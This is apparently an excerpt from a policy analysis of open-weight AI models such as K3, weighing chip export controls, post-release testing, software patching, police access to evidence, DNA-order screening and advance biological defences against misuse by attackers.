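Chip controls are the only measure in the table that can affect a foreign developer before it trains a model, whether or not it wants American customers. They are also hard to enforce. Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Moonshot reportedly had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If the controls work, they delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

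Testing a downloadable model after its release shows companies and governments what attackers can now do, but it cannot stop anyone from using the model. After K3's evaluation, for example, owners of small, poorly defended networks had reason to fear automated attacks that would previously have required a human expert. The evaluation helps only those owners who hear about it and can afford to respond.

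### Defences that do not depend on the model

Software companies can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines within days. They can also use open models to look for flaws and investigate attacks, as Hugging Face did. But finding flaws faster helps only if people can keep up with the fixes, and maintainers already had a long backlog when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Governments could pay for maintainers and for replacing hospital equipment too old to receive fixes, which would help defend against attacks that use any model.

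K3 is large enough for computing providers to control some of its use. Just holding its weights takes about 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost roughly $60 an hour at $3 per processor. Compressed versions will need less memory, however. Feng also reports that Alibaba and Huawei have adapted computers with their own chips to run K3, so an attacker could rent machines from a provider that American law does not reach.

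Police lose a source of evidence when criminals move to open models. Investigators can ask the company that runs a closed service for a suspect's account records, but if the suspect ran K3 at home, they may have to seize or hack the computer. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) notes that most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models, and argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open ones before criminals routinely use them. Clarifying the law is inexpensive and needs no agreement with any developer. Investigatory powers work best against crimes that involve preparation and several people, because police have more chances to notice them.

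An attacker who wants to make a pathogen must also do physical work. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The attacker faces the same screening whether the instructions came from K3, a closed model or a textbook. Attackers can avoid it if they find a seller that doesn't screen, so governments would have to require screening by all sellers, preferably in many countries.

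If those checks fail, defenders have no equivalent of a software patch. Suppose a new infection starts with 100 people and doubles every week. After two weeks, when a software company might already have released a patch, 400 people have been infected, and after 16 weeks 6.5 million have. The first covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and producing and delivering enough doses took much longer. Amodei cites the American covid-19 vaccine programme when he argues that biological defence would take years even in the best case. A model can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer the vaccine.

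Governments can prepare some biological defences in advance, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for new viruses. These work against many pathogens, so governments need not know which one an attacker would choose. But they still take longer to put in place than software fixes, which affects how to respond when a test finds that a model is dangerous. If a model's main danger is hacking, keeping its weights private for a few months gives companies time to find and repair many of the flaws it could exploit. A few months would barely be enough to begin building defences against a pathogen, so there is a much stronger case for never publishing the weights of a model that gives serious help with one.
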